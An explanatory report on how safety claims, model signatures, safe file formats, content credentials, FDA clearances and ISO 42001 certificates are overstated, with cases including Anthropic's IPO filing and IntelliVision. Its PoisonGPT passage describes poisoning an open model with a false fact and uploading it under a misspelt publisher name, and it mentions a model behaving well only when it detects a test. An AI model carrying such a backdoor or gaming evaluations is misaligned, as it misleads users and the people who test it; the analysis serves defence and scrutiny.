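In the best-known passage, which is about extinction, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run them with appropriate safeguards. ABC News summarised this as Anthropic saying that its own products could pose an existential risk, and Nolan's article does much the same. Both go further than the quoted sentence, which shows that a warning, like an assurance, can lose its scope in a headline. In that sentence, Anthropic reports other people's concerns about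 what a class of systems could do without appropriate safeguards, and leaves open whether Claude belongs to that class.

Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to sell shares, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because Nolan compares the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which makes "concerns have been raised" a very mild description.

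The risk factors are also limited to what could hurt Anthropic's business and, through it, the value of the shares. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a passage on flaws that might spread from one version of Claude to the next and be hard to detect. Anthropic warns that its ability to deploy advanced models "could be adversely affected" as a result. The filing presents even a catastrophe as an insurance problem, since the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them, which securities law didn't require Anthropic to write.

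Someone who reads the risk factors will get a fairly accurate idea of the safeguards and will know that a "commitment to safety" does not mean the models are safe. But the risk factors are 69,800 words long, which takes more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most people who buy the shares will probably never try, and some who hear about the warnings may trust the company more for having made them. The warnings would then create a halo effect, even though they are supposed to correct that impression. This is a guess that nobody has tested on Anthropic's investors.

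### The critics' case and Anthropic's

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, safety researchers, and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

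The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes a disconnect between the company's branding and its "reckless" attempt to build AI that improves itself. According to Constantin, the organisation charges that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it has weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

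The filing supports the first charge, at least as Mowshowitz reads it. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

But all three charges are about how the company behaves, and the critics' slogan, "not a safe AI company", can also be read as a judgment of its products. Its scope is as unclear as that of the branding they object to. Someone could accept every charge and still find that Claude is the safest chatbot for a thirteen-year-old.

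Amodei defends Anthropic with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others. He gave this answer after Nathan Calvin of Encode asked why anyone should trust Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In Anthropic's video for investors, he said the company must manage the technology's risks carefully while delivering its benefits and running a viable business (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as hoping for "an age of miracles").

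OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, which is some evidence for the race to the top. But if competitors copy Anthropic, they may also copy it when it drops a commitment. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that most such limits have to apply to the whole industry. That is a reasonable position on policy, since a pause by one company might only give the lead to a less careful one, but it is a much weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

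### Vague praise, false statements and half-truths

Whether any of this is illegal depends on what kind of statement Anthropic made. Securities law treats four cases differently:

| Kind of statement | Invented example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Vague praise | "We care deeply about safety" | Too vague for investors to rely on, so no liability |
| Specific false statement | "Our classifiers check every user's answers" | Liability if the fact matters to investors |
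| Half-truth | "We have safeguards against misuse", when people have already got round them | Liability if what is missing makes the statement misleading |
| Silence | Nothing about safeguards | Often no liability, but a prospectus must include certain facts |

Lawyers call vague praise "puffery". In a 2009 case about JPMorgan Chase, investors complained that the bank had boasted of its integrity and disciplined risk management. A federal appeals court held that no investor would take such statements seriously, because almost every investment bank makes them. The court added that a bank's reputation can matter a great deal to investors even when its statements about that reputation do not. Courts may therefore disregard statements that help to create a halo effect.

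Anthropic's "commitment" to safety is probably puffery as well. The court's reasoning applies less neatly here, because the critics say Anthropic alone among its rivals presents itself as an AI safety company. If they are right, the phrase distinguishes it from its competitors. But it is hard to think of a measurement that would prove the commitment false.

Specific claims about AI are easier to check. In January 2025, the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which had told investors that its AI for taking spoken drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-takers. Most orders still needed human help, which the SEC could show by finding out how they were handled. It ordered Presto to stop violating the law but imposed no fine. An AI company that exempted some users from its classifiers, as Anthropic has, would be making the same kind of mistake if it claimed that the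 classifiers checked every user's answers.

The Supreme Court explained the difference between half-truths and silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that threatened demand for this oil, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. When the company announced in 2018 that its storage business had shrunk, its shares fell about 41%. The court held unanimously that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that deals with misleading statements. It compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

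Anthropic's passage about its safeguards says that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Saying only that the safeguards exist would have been a half-truth. It also matters that the passage discloses past circumvention as well as the future risk. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors pursue claims against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over warnings that privacy failures could harm its business, because Google had already discovered such a failure and had not disclosed it.

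The phrase "concerns have been raised" is a harder case, given Amodei's own estimate, but a court would probably not call it a half-truth. The estimate is a public opinion about AI in general, and anyone who reads the sentence learns that people inside Anthropic worry about extinction.

*Macquarie* protects a company less when it first sells shares. A separate law covers registration statements, the documents that contain the prospectus. Under that law, investors can also sue if the company left out a fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. The rules require a company to discuss the important factors that make the investment risky, which helps explain why Anthropic's list is so long. Congress also excluded first share sales from the legal protection it gives forecasts, so a prediction about curing diseases carries more legal risk in this prospectus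 than it would in a later annual report.

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its share sale until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless announced on 18 November that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and that the SEC had declared the registration statement effective that day.

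"Declared effective" means only that Anthropic may sell the shares, but readers could easily mistake it for official approval of what the company says about safety. The prospectus cover carries a standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate, and that telling anyone otherwise is a criminal offence.

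## Integrity: signed files, safe formats and proof of origin

In computer security, a file has integrity if nobody has tampered with it. Such a file can still contain falsehoods or a badly behaved model. Assuming otherwise because "integrity" can also mean honesty is a jingle fallacy. Security engineers know the difference, but announcements of their tools sometimes confuse the two meanings.

### What a valid signature proves

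Software checks integrity by comparing hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and always gives the same code for the same file. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" with 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible codes (about 10⁷⁷), so two different files will practically never share one by accident, and nobody knows how to produce such a pair on purpose. Changing a single number in a model therefore changes its hash.

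A hash on a website offers little protection by itself, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash next to it. Publishers solve this with a digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The publisher creates signatures with a private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, but can't use it to create new ones. The procedure for AI models in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) has four main steps:

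1. The publisher computes a hash for each of the model's files, such as its weights and settings.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key.
3. The user checks the signature with the public key, and decides whether to trust the signer.
4. The user computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the signature invalid.

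A valid signature proves that the files match the ones somebody signed with that private key. To find out who that was, the user usually needs a digital certificate, a signed file that links a key to a name. (It has nothing to do with the certificates that companies get from auditors and put in their advertising.)

A model's signature doesn't show that the signer is honest or that the model is any good, and it can't reveal tampering that happened before the signing, for instance by an insider. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests that developers also sign their test results, which would prove that a particular company published a score and that nobody has changed it since. But a company can sign a false score, and signing a BBQ score doesn't make it a better measure of bias.

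Some promoters of signing claim more. Google (2025) accurately describes its signing library as a way to check that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers", but later in the post says that if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". Users can then trust that the model is unaltered, but developers can train a model on secure computers and still produce one that gives terrible medical advice. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, similarly go from explaining that signing lets people check a model's source and detect tampering to concluding that signing lets organisations verify "integrity, provenance, and trustworthiness".

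The best argument for the wider claim is probably that signing creates accountability, which *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) lists among the core guarantees of signing. A company that signs its models can't easily deny having published them, so it has more reason to be careful. But careless companies can sign their models too, and Google's library makes signing easy.

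### Signed models and PoisonGPT

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security showed how someone might pass off an altered model as the original. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen was unlikely to catch a false answer about the moon, so this result shows only that a model can pass a safety benchmark and still contain a fault the benchmark doesn't cover.

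People downloaded the altered model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh thought most of these people knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. Mithril was promoting a product for proving where models come from, and Hugging Face remarked that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement.

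Google (2023) argued that signatures would make such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. It would have failed the check if Mithril had kept EleutherAI's signature. If Mithril had instead signed the altered model under its own name, the signature would have been valid, and a user who didn't look closely at the signer's name would not have noticed the attack from it.

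Huynh and Hardouin wanted proof of a model's origin "to guarantee AI safety". Such proof would have exposed PoisonGPT, but Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed that people can know how a developer made a model without knowing how the model behaves.

Even the narrow claim that nobody has altered a model often covers less than users might think. Publishers commonly sign only some of the files, such as the weights, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). Attackers can then change the unsigned templates and settings, which also affect the model's behaviour. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that someone still has to check the signatures manually when servers download models, and signatures give no protection if this step is skipped.

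People who run models on their own computers tend to use a different file from the one the developer signed. They usually download a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory and is often made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the conversion and check that the result was identical.

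This doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with them. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Signatures from the people who make the copies would not be enough, because someone who hides a backdoor in a copy can also sign it validly.

### What a "safe" file format prevents

A model file can harm a computer before anyone uses the model. The popular software PyTorch saves models in a format called pickle, which can store code that runs when somebody loads the file. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores the model's numbers and a description of their layout, but no code.

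In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week checking one version of the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists their main questions, including whether attackers could use the library to run code and whether it checked its input properly. None concerned how models behave. The consultants found ten problems and rated none high-severity, though they left one unrated. Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten.

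One of the problems let an attacker add data to the end of a safetensors file so that it was also a valid model in another format. Two programs could then load different models from the same file, and checking its hash and signature would not reveal this. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end.

The unrated problem was in a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The tool has to open the PyTorch file first, so malicious code in it could run during the conversion. The documentation called the new file "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it", which was carefully worded to cover only the new file, but it had no warning that the conversion itself could be dangerous. Hugging Face added one.

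EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains what the consultants looked for and concedes that nobody can prove the absence of flaws, but its headline omits these limits. If Mithril had saved PoisonGPT in this format, the model would have loaded without running hidden code and still given the same false answer about Gagarin. When safetensors later joined the PyTorch Foundation, the headline of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* ended with "to Secure AI Model Execution". The format protects a computer while it loads a model, but doesn't stop a running agent from deleting files.

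The word "safe" seems to reassure even people who work with these files. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) showed two scripts for Keras, another machine-learning library, to 53 people who had experience loading or sharing models. The scripts differed only in whether a setting called safe_mode was on. Turning it on raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 and cut the number of people worried about hidden code from 44 to 8.

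Some of that change was reasonable, because safe_mode blocks one well-known way of hiding code. But Digregorio and colleagues had found flaws that let code run anyway, and Google's security team told them that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible". They also uploaded two malicious files to Hugging Face in a format that none of its scanners supported, and the site labelled both "Safe".

PyTorch has a similar setting with a plainer name, weights_only, which raised comfort only from 5.9 to 7.0. The name may explain the smaller effect, but the setting also makes users get part of the model's code separately, which could have worried them. The survey was small, and while it shows overconfidence about hidden code, the danger safe_mode is meant to prevent, it doesn't show that the label also made people trust the model's answers.

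### Content Credentials and the truth of a picture

Content Credentials apply signatures to photographs and other media, following a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches signed statements about how someone made or changed the image, along with a hash that ties them to it. Nikon says its cameras can record the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.

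Under the C2PA specification, software checks whether the statements belong to the image, have the correct form and remain unaltered. It does not check whether what the image shows is true, so a photograph of a staged protest can have valid credentials. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) explains that valid credentials can document how a file was produced but do not verify that the event in it occurred.

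In August 2025, Nikon (2025) introduced these credentials on its Z6III camera as part of a service that "increases the credibility of images". Within about a week, it confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera had made the signature, and nobody had altered the file afterwards, but the credentials made an AI image look like a photograph.

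Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. But the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug image. It failed only when Horshack turned that check on in the settings.

The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A revoked certificate is therefore not evidence that a picture is fake.

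Nikon's fault was in one camera, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the C2PA specifications themselves fail to meet their claimed security goals. They advise against relying on the specifications yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. If they are right, people should be cautious about an image's recorded origin as well as its truth.

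People's responses to labels on AI-generated images can show whether they confuse origin with truth. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had 1,354 people judge news posts that combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

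A small amount of this could be justified. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts have AI images and half of those make false claims, while 80 of the other 800 posts are false. Without labels, a reader should expect 18% of posts to be false. With perfect labels, a reader should expect 50% of labelled posts and 10% of the rest to be false, so the lack of a label is a slight reason to believe a post. Real labels are far from perfect, partly because a screenshot removes C2PA data. The study didn't test the Content Credentials badge, which might have a different effect because it can appear on genuine photographs.

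### Attestation: which model is running

A signed file doesn't show which model a company's servers are running. Attestation can show this. As Liu and Tsai describe it, the hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In a typical system, the chip holds a private key from its manufacturer. It hashes the software as it loads, then signs the hash together with a random number the customer has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

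If the hash includes the weights, the report identifies the exact model. This would be useful to customers, since a company can change a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But the report covers only what the chip has hashed. A company could change a filter on another machine without changing the report.

The attestation report also provides no evidence about how the model behaves. A system running PoisonGPT would still produce a valid report. A customer who wants to know about behaviour needs test results for the model whose hash is in the report. Attestation can then show that the running model is the one that was tested.

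The hardware could also sign a statement that a certain model got a certain score on a certain set of questions. That would catch a company that invented its scores or secretly tested a different model. It wouldn't help if the questions measured the wrong thing, or if the model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test.

### The browser padlock

The best-measured case of people reading too much into a security check is the padlock that browsers used to show beside a web address. It meant that the site used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read or change the data, but a fraudulent shop can use HTTPS too.

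In *It builds trust with the customers*, Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the padlock meant, and let them choose several answers. Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% chose it together with other kinds of protection, and 30% chose only other kinds. The 11% figure somewhat overstates the misunderstanding, because 70% included the right answer, and some of them may have seen little difference between a secure connection and a secure website. But 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, which is a much larger claim than that the connection is secure.

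Before answering that question, the participants had looked at an unfamiliar online shop. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon or no icon, then showed everyone a panel from Chrome with the words "connection is secure". This table gives the share who said they would probably continue with their order:

| Icon | All participants | Those who mentioned the padlock or its absence | The same people after seeing the panel |
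|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| No icon | 50% | 17% | 78% |

The random assignment means that the icons caused the differences among all participants, though the loss of a familiar symbol probably alarmed some people. The last column shows a more surprising result: an accurate statement about the connection persuaded most of the doubters to buy from a shop they knew nothing about. Perhaps they had worried only about the connection, but the panel gave them no reason to think the shop was honest.

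Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge that people are less likely to think about the icon in ordinary browsing than in a survey that asks about trust. But they cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of HTTPS.

The padlock may have been weak evidence of a careful website when HTTPS was rare, but nearly all phishing sites now use HTTPS, according to the Chromium Blog. Suppose that 99% of honest sites and 95% of phishing sites have a padlock, and that someone is 90% sure a site is honest. Seeing the padlock should raise their confidence to only 90.4%, and any further rise is spillover.

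Google had already redesigned Chrome's padlock in 2016 because so many people misunderstood it. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with the tune icon, which has no obvious connection with safety. The next month, Google proposed that sites such as Hugging Face put a badge on every signed model. Mithril could have earned that badge for PoisonGPT just by signing it.

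## Clearances, test results and certificates used in marketing

Companies often advertise the approval of an outsider, such as a regulator, a government laboratory or an auditor. People have good reason to trust an outsider more than the seller. But the advertisement may be about something other than what the outsider examined.

### What FDA clearance covers

A company often needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medical device in the United States. To apply, it submits a notification called a 510(k). According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market.

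The new device must have the same intended use, or medical purpose, as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

This is a bridging argument written into law, and it includes the premise about differences that Yuan and colleagues' faulty example lacked. Its conclusion still only compares the new device with an older one. The FDA may have cleared that older device by comparing it with a still older one, and the chain of comparisons can go back to a device on sale before 28 May 1976.

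Clearance also differs from approval, which the FDA reserves for the riskiest devices and which requires a separate application. Under *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval", and a company that uses its clearance to imply official approval is breaking the law. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, describes warning letters on this subject and adds that companies may not claim approval just because they have registered with the FDA and listed their device.

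### How marketing compares with clearance documents

In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs checked whether companies advertised AI that their clearance documents didn't mention. They searched by hand through devices the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022, and picked the 119 with significant software from about 1,100 that had a public summary.

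They called a device "discrepant" if its web page said it used AI, or used terms such as "machine learning" or "algorithm", but its clearance summary did not mention AI and the FDA's public list of AI devices did not include it. They called a device "contentious" if its marketing only hinted at AI, for instance with the word "smart". They found 15 discrepant devices (12.6%) and 8 contentious ones (6.7%). For the other 96, the marketing and the summary agreed.

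The 12.6% discrepancy rate understates the problem among AI products, because 52 of the 96 consistent devices did not mention AI in either place. Of the remaining 67 devices, whose marketing claimed or suggested AI, 15 (22%) were discrepant and another 8 (12%) were contentious.

On the other hand, some of the discrepancies may be harmless. Companies write the public summaries themselves, and the FDA may have seen details of the AI in the full application that the summaries leave out. "Algorithm" can describe nearly all software, not just AI. Clark and colleagues say they did not mean to suggest that anyone was selling unsafe devices.

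Clark and colleagues counted the NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system for the brain, as one of the discrepant devices because its clearance summary mentioned an algorithm but did not discuss AI. According to the summary, doctors use the device alongside standard practice to measure and display the speed of blood flow, and to detect clots or other particles passing through. Its advertisement promised "cutting-edge AI" and said that the device captures blood flow data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases".

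The other difference between the two texts probably matters more to a patient. A thermometer can measure a fever accurately without showing which infection caused it. Similarly, clearance for measuring blood flow is weak evidence that a device can identify disease. The maker could reply that the advertisement later describes the device as giving doctors information to guide their diagnosis, which is closer to the summary.

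Under current federal regulations (eCFR), advertising is one kind of evidence of a device's intended use, and the FDA requires a new 510(k) for a new intended use. A company that gets its software cleared for measurement and then advertises it for diagnosis may therefore be selling a device that the FDA has not cleared.

Clark and colleagues' own wording shows how easily the scope of a clearance gets lost. They describe some devices as "not approved by the FDA for use of AI or ML" (machine learning). A 510(k) is a clearance, not an approval, and the FDA grants it for a device's medical purpose. A mention of AI in the summary doesn't mean the FDA has endorsed the AI for anything else.

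More recent studies have looked at the evidence behind clearances instead of the marketing. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers all the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, and reports finding published tests of patient outcomes for only three. The automated search may have missed some studies, but even if it found only one in ten, about 98% of the devices would still have no such test. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, also report gaps in testing and a lack of evidence that radiology devices work equally well in other clinical settings. Even when a company describes its clearance accurately, a patient who takes it to mean "this device makes people healthier" will usually be going beyond the evidence.

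### IntelliVision's claims about accuracy and bias

IntelliVision, a San Jose company, sold face recognition software used in home security systems and smart home panels. Residents could register their faces and scan them to get access. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of making claims it couldn't support.

Much of the evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests algorithms submitted by their developers. Face recognition software can make two kinds of error. In a false match, the software identifies two people as the same person, which on a home panel could let in a stranger. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person, which could lock out a resident.

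The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that, to compare groups, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then works out the false match rate separately by sex, age group and region of birth. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 12 in 100,000 for another. A resident from the second group would then be 12 times as likely to have the panel open for a stranger of the same sex, age group and region, but no one could tell this from the overall rate.

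IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The FTC's complaint compares the company's claims with those results and with its own records:

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among NIST's 100 best algorithms by false non-match rate in December 2023 |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and the company had no testing to support the claim |
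| Training on "millions of faces" | Images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| A system that "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Too little testing for a claim without qualifications |

The ranking in the first row comes from NIST's one-to-one test, in which an algorithm compares two photographs. NIST also has a one-to-many test, in which the algorithm searches a database for a face. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, an algorithm IntelliVision submitted to that test in 2022 ranked 74th in one category and 95th in another. Those ranks are better, but they would hardly justify the claim either.

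Quartz found an IntelliVision fact sheet in which the company claimed accuracy "as high as +99%" for its software. A figure like this is almost useless to a buyer, because "as high as" describes only the best result. It also doesn't show whether the company counted false positives or false negatives, or at what threshold.

IntelliVision based its claim about bias on its training data. Its website promised zero bias "through model training with millions of faces from datasets from around the world". NIST lists under-representation in training data as one possible cause of unequal false match rates, so varied data may well help. But finding out whether it has helped requires measuring the error rates, which NIST had done. The company's altered copies couldn't add the relevant kind of variety, because the data still contained only about 100,000 people.

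IntelliVision might have had a better argument if its algorithm had been truly accurate. NIST (2019) found that in one-to-many searches the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. This is some evidence that the two qualities go together, but an accurate algorithm isn't necessarily equitable. Error rates for each group were already published, so nobody needed to infer one quality from the other.

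The FTC does not allege that IntelliVision advertised its NIST results. If the company had written "tested by NIST", the words would have been true. Many customers would probably have taken them as praise, even though NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) includes a notice that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement.

Even excellent NIST results would have covered only part of what a homeowner cares about. NIST measures false non-matches by comparing photographs from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits. It warns that these errors can become more common for people with dark skin when lighting is poor, and for very tall or short people when the camera is at the wrong height. An algorithm with similar error rates across groups in NIST's test could therefore make more errors for some groups in a dim hallway.

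### Who has to explain what "bias" means

FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case but did not want it read as a definition of bias. Equal error rates are only one possible standard. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he notes that some people would judge a system by whether its developers meant to discriminate, or by how hard they tried to avoid disparities, while others would ask whether the disparities reflect real differences.

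But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it. Ferguson concluded that the company therefore needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. He based this on FTC policy statements from 1984, under which a seller is liable if any meaning reasonable consumers take from a claim is false.

Applied to AI products in general, this principle would require a developer that advertised a chatbot as "safe" to have evidence about every harm that a reasonable customer might think of, or to specify the harms it meant. The principle gives sellers another reason to prefer vague praise, such as saying they "care about fairness".

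### What the final order forbids

The FTC finalized its order against IntelliVision in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote, after receiving no public comments. The *Decision and Order* prohibits the company from misrepresenting how accurate its software is, how it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it detects photographs and videos held up to the camera.

The order also bars IntelliVision from making any claim about accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless the company already has "competent and reliable testing" to support it, even if the claim turns out to be true. Qualified people must have done the testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept.

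For each test, the company has to record the number of images, the number of different people in them, and any technique it used to alter the images. These details would make it hard to present 100,000 people as millions again. The company must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. However, it doesn't have to publish any of this, so customers will still depend largely on NIST or the FTC to check those claims.

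The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine, but the FTC announced in December that each future violation could cost IntelliVision up to $51,744. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems. A management system consists of a company's policies, responsibilities, records and reviews. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps write the standard but does not certify anyone. Independent certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

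In *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), the certifier Schellman says that auditors compare the company's management system with clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, which cover areas such as leadership, planning and support.

Suppose a company requires staff to test every model for bias and a named manager to approve the results. The auditors can check that the tests took place and that the manager signed. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum safety score, so two companies could hold the same certificate and release models that behave very differently.

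Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate that January under the headline "Anthropic achieves ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI". It correctly explains in the first sentence that the certificate is for "our AI management system". It also fairly describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a framework for finding and reducing risks. Later it hopes the certificate will give the public further assurance of "our strong commitment to AI safety". This last claim is about motives, and while a careful company would probably get the certificate, so might one that only wanted to satisfy its business customers.

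The announcement doesn't include the certificate's scope statement, which defines the activities the auditors covered. Anthropic refers readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms that the company has an entry for the standard but doesn't give the scope either. On a support page, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifications for its commercial products and refers users of consumer products, such as Claude Free and Claude Pro, to a different page. A parent whose child uses the free app therefore can't assume that the first list applies.

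ServiceNow, a business software company that develops AI agents, gave the scope of its certification in a footnote to the announcement. The certification is "limited to" the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, in the company's role as a producer and provider of AI. It also follows a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. A statement of applicability lists which of the standard's controls a company uses and explains why it left out the others.

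In the main text of the announcement, ServiceNow writes of "upholding recognized standards of safety, security, and ethics", which a reader could take as a description of its agents. The footnote does mention agents, including some that use other companies' models, but only to identify the work that the management system governs. This doesn't mean that the auditors tested the agents, let alone the other companies' models. The certificate also applies to ServiceNow's role as a producer and provider of AI, so it presumably doesn't cover software that its own recruiters buy from another company.

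### How IBM's certificate moved to its models

When IBM first announced its ISO 42001 certification, it correctly identified the developer as the holder. In the headline, IBM called itself the "first major open-source AI model developer" to earn the certification.

When IBM launched its Granite 4.0 language models, Soule and Bergmann attributed the company's certificate to the models, calling them "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification" in *IBM Granite 4.0*. In the same sentence, they mention that IBM signs the models cryptographically. A signature does belong to a particular model file, which may make it easier to assume that the certificate does too.

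Others repeated the claim. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that the models "are ISO 42001 certified" and that the certification comes from ISO, although ISO doesn't issue certificates. But it also quotes Schellman's chief executive describing IBM as one of the first open-source model *providers* to be certified. Nemko Digital, part of a group that tests and certifies products, also calls Granite 4.0 the first open-source models to receive the certification.

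Accreditation rules are supposed to prevent this. To be accredited, a body that certifies management systems must follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under that standard, the certifier's clients may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could interpret as showing that a product conforms to a standard. They may state that they have a certified management system, but they may not imply that the certifier has certified a product, service or process, or that the certificate covers activities outside its scope.

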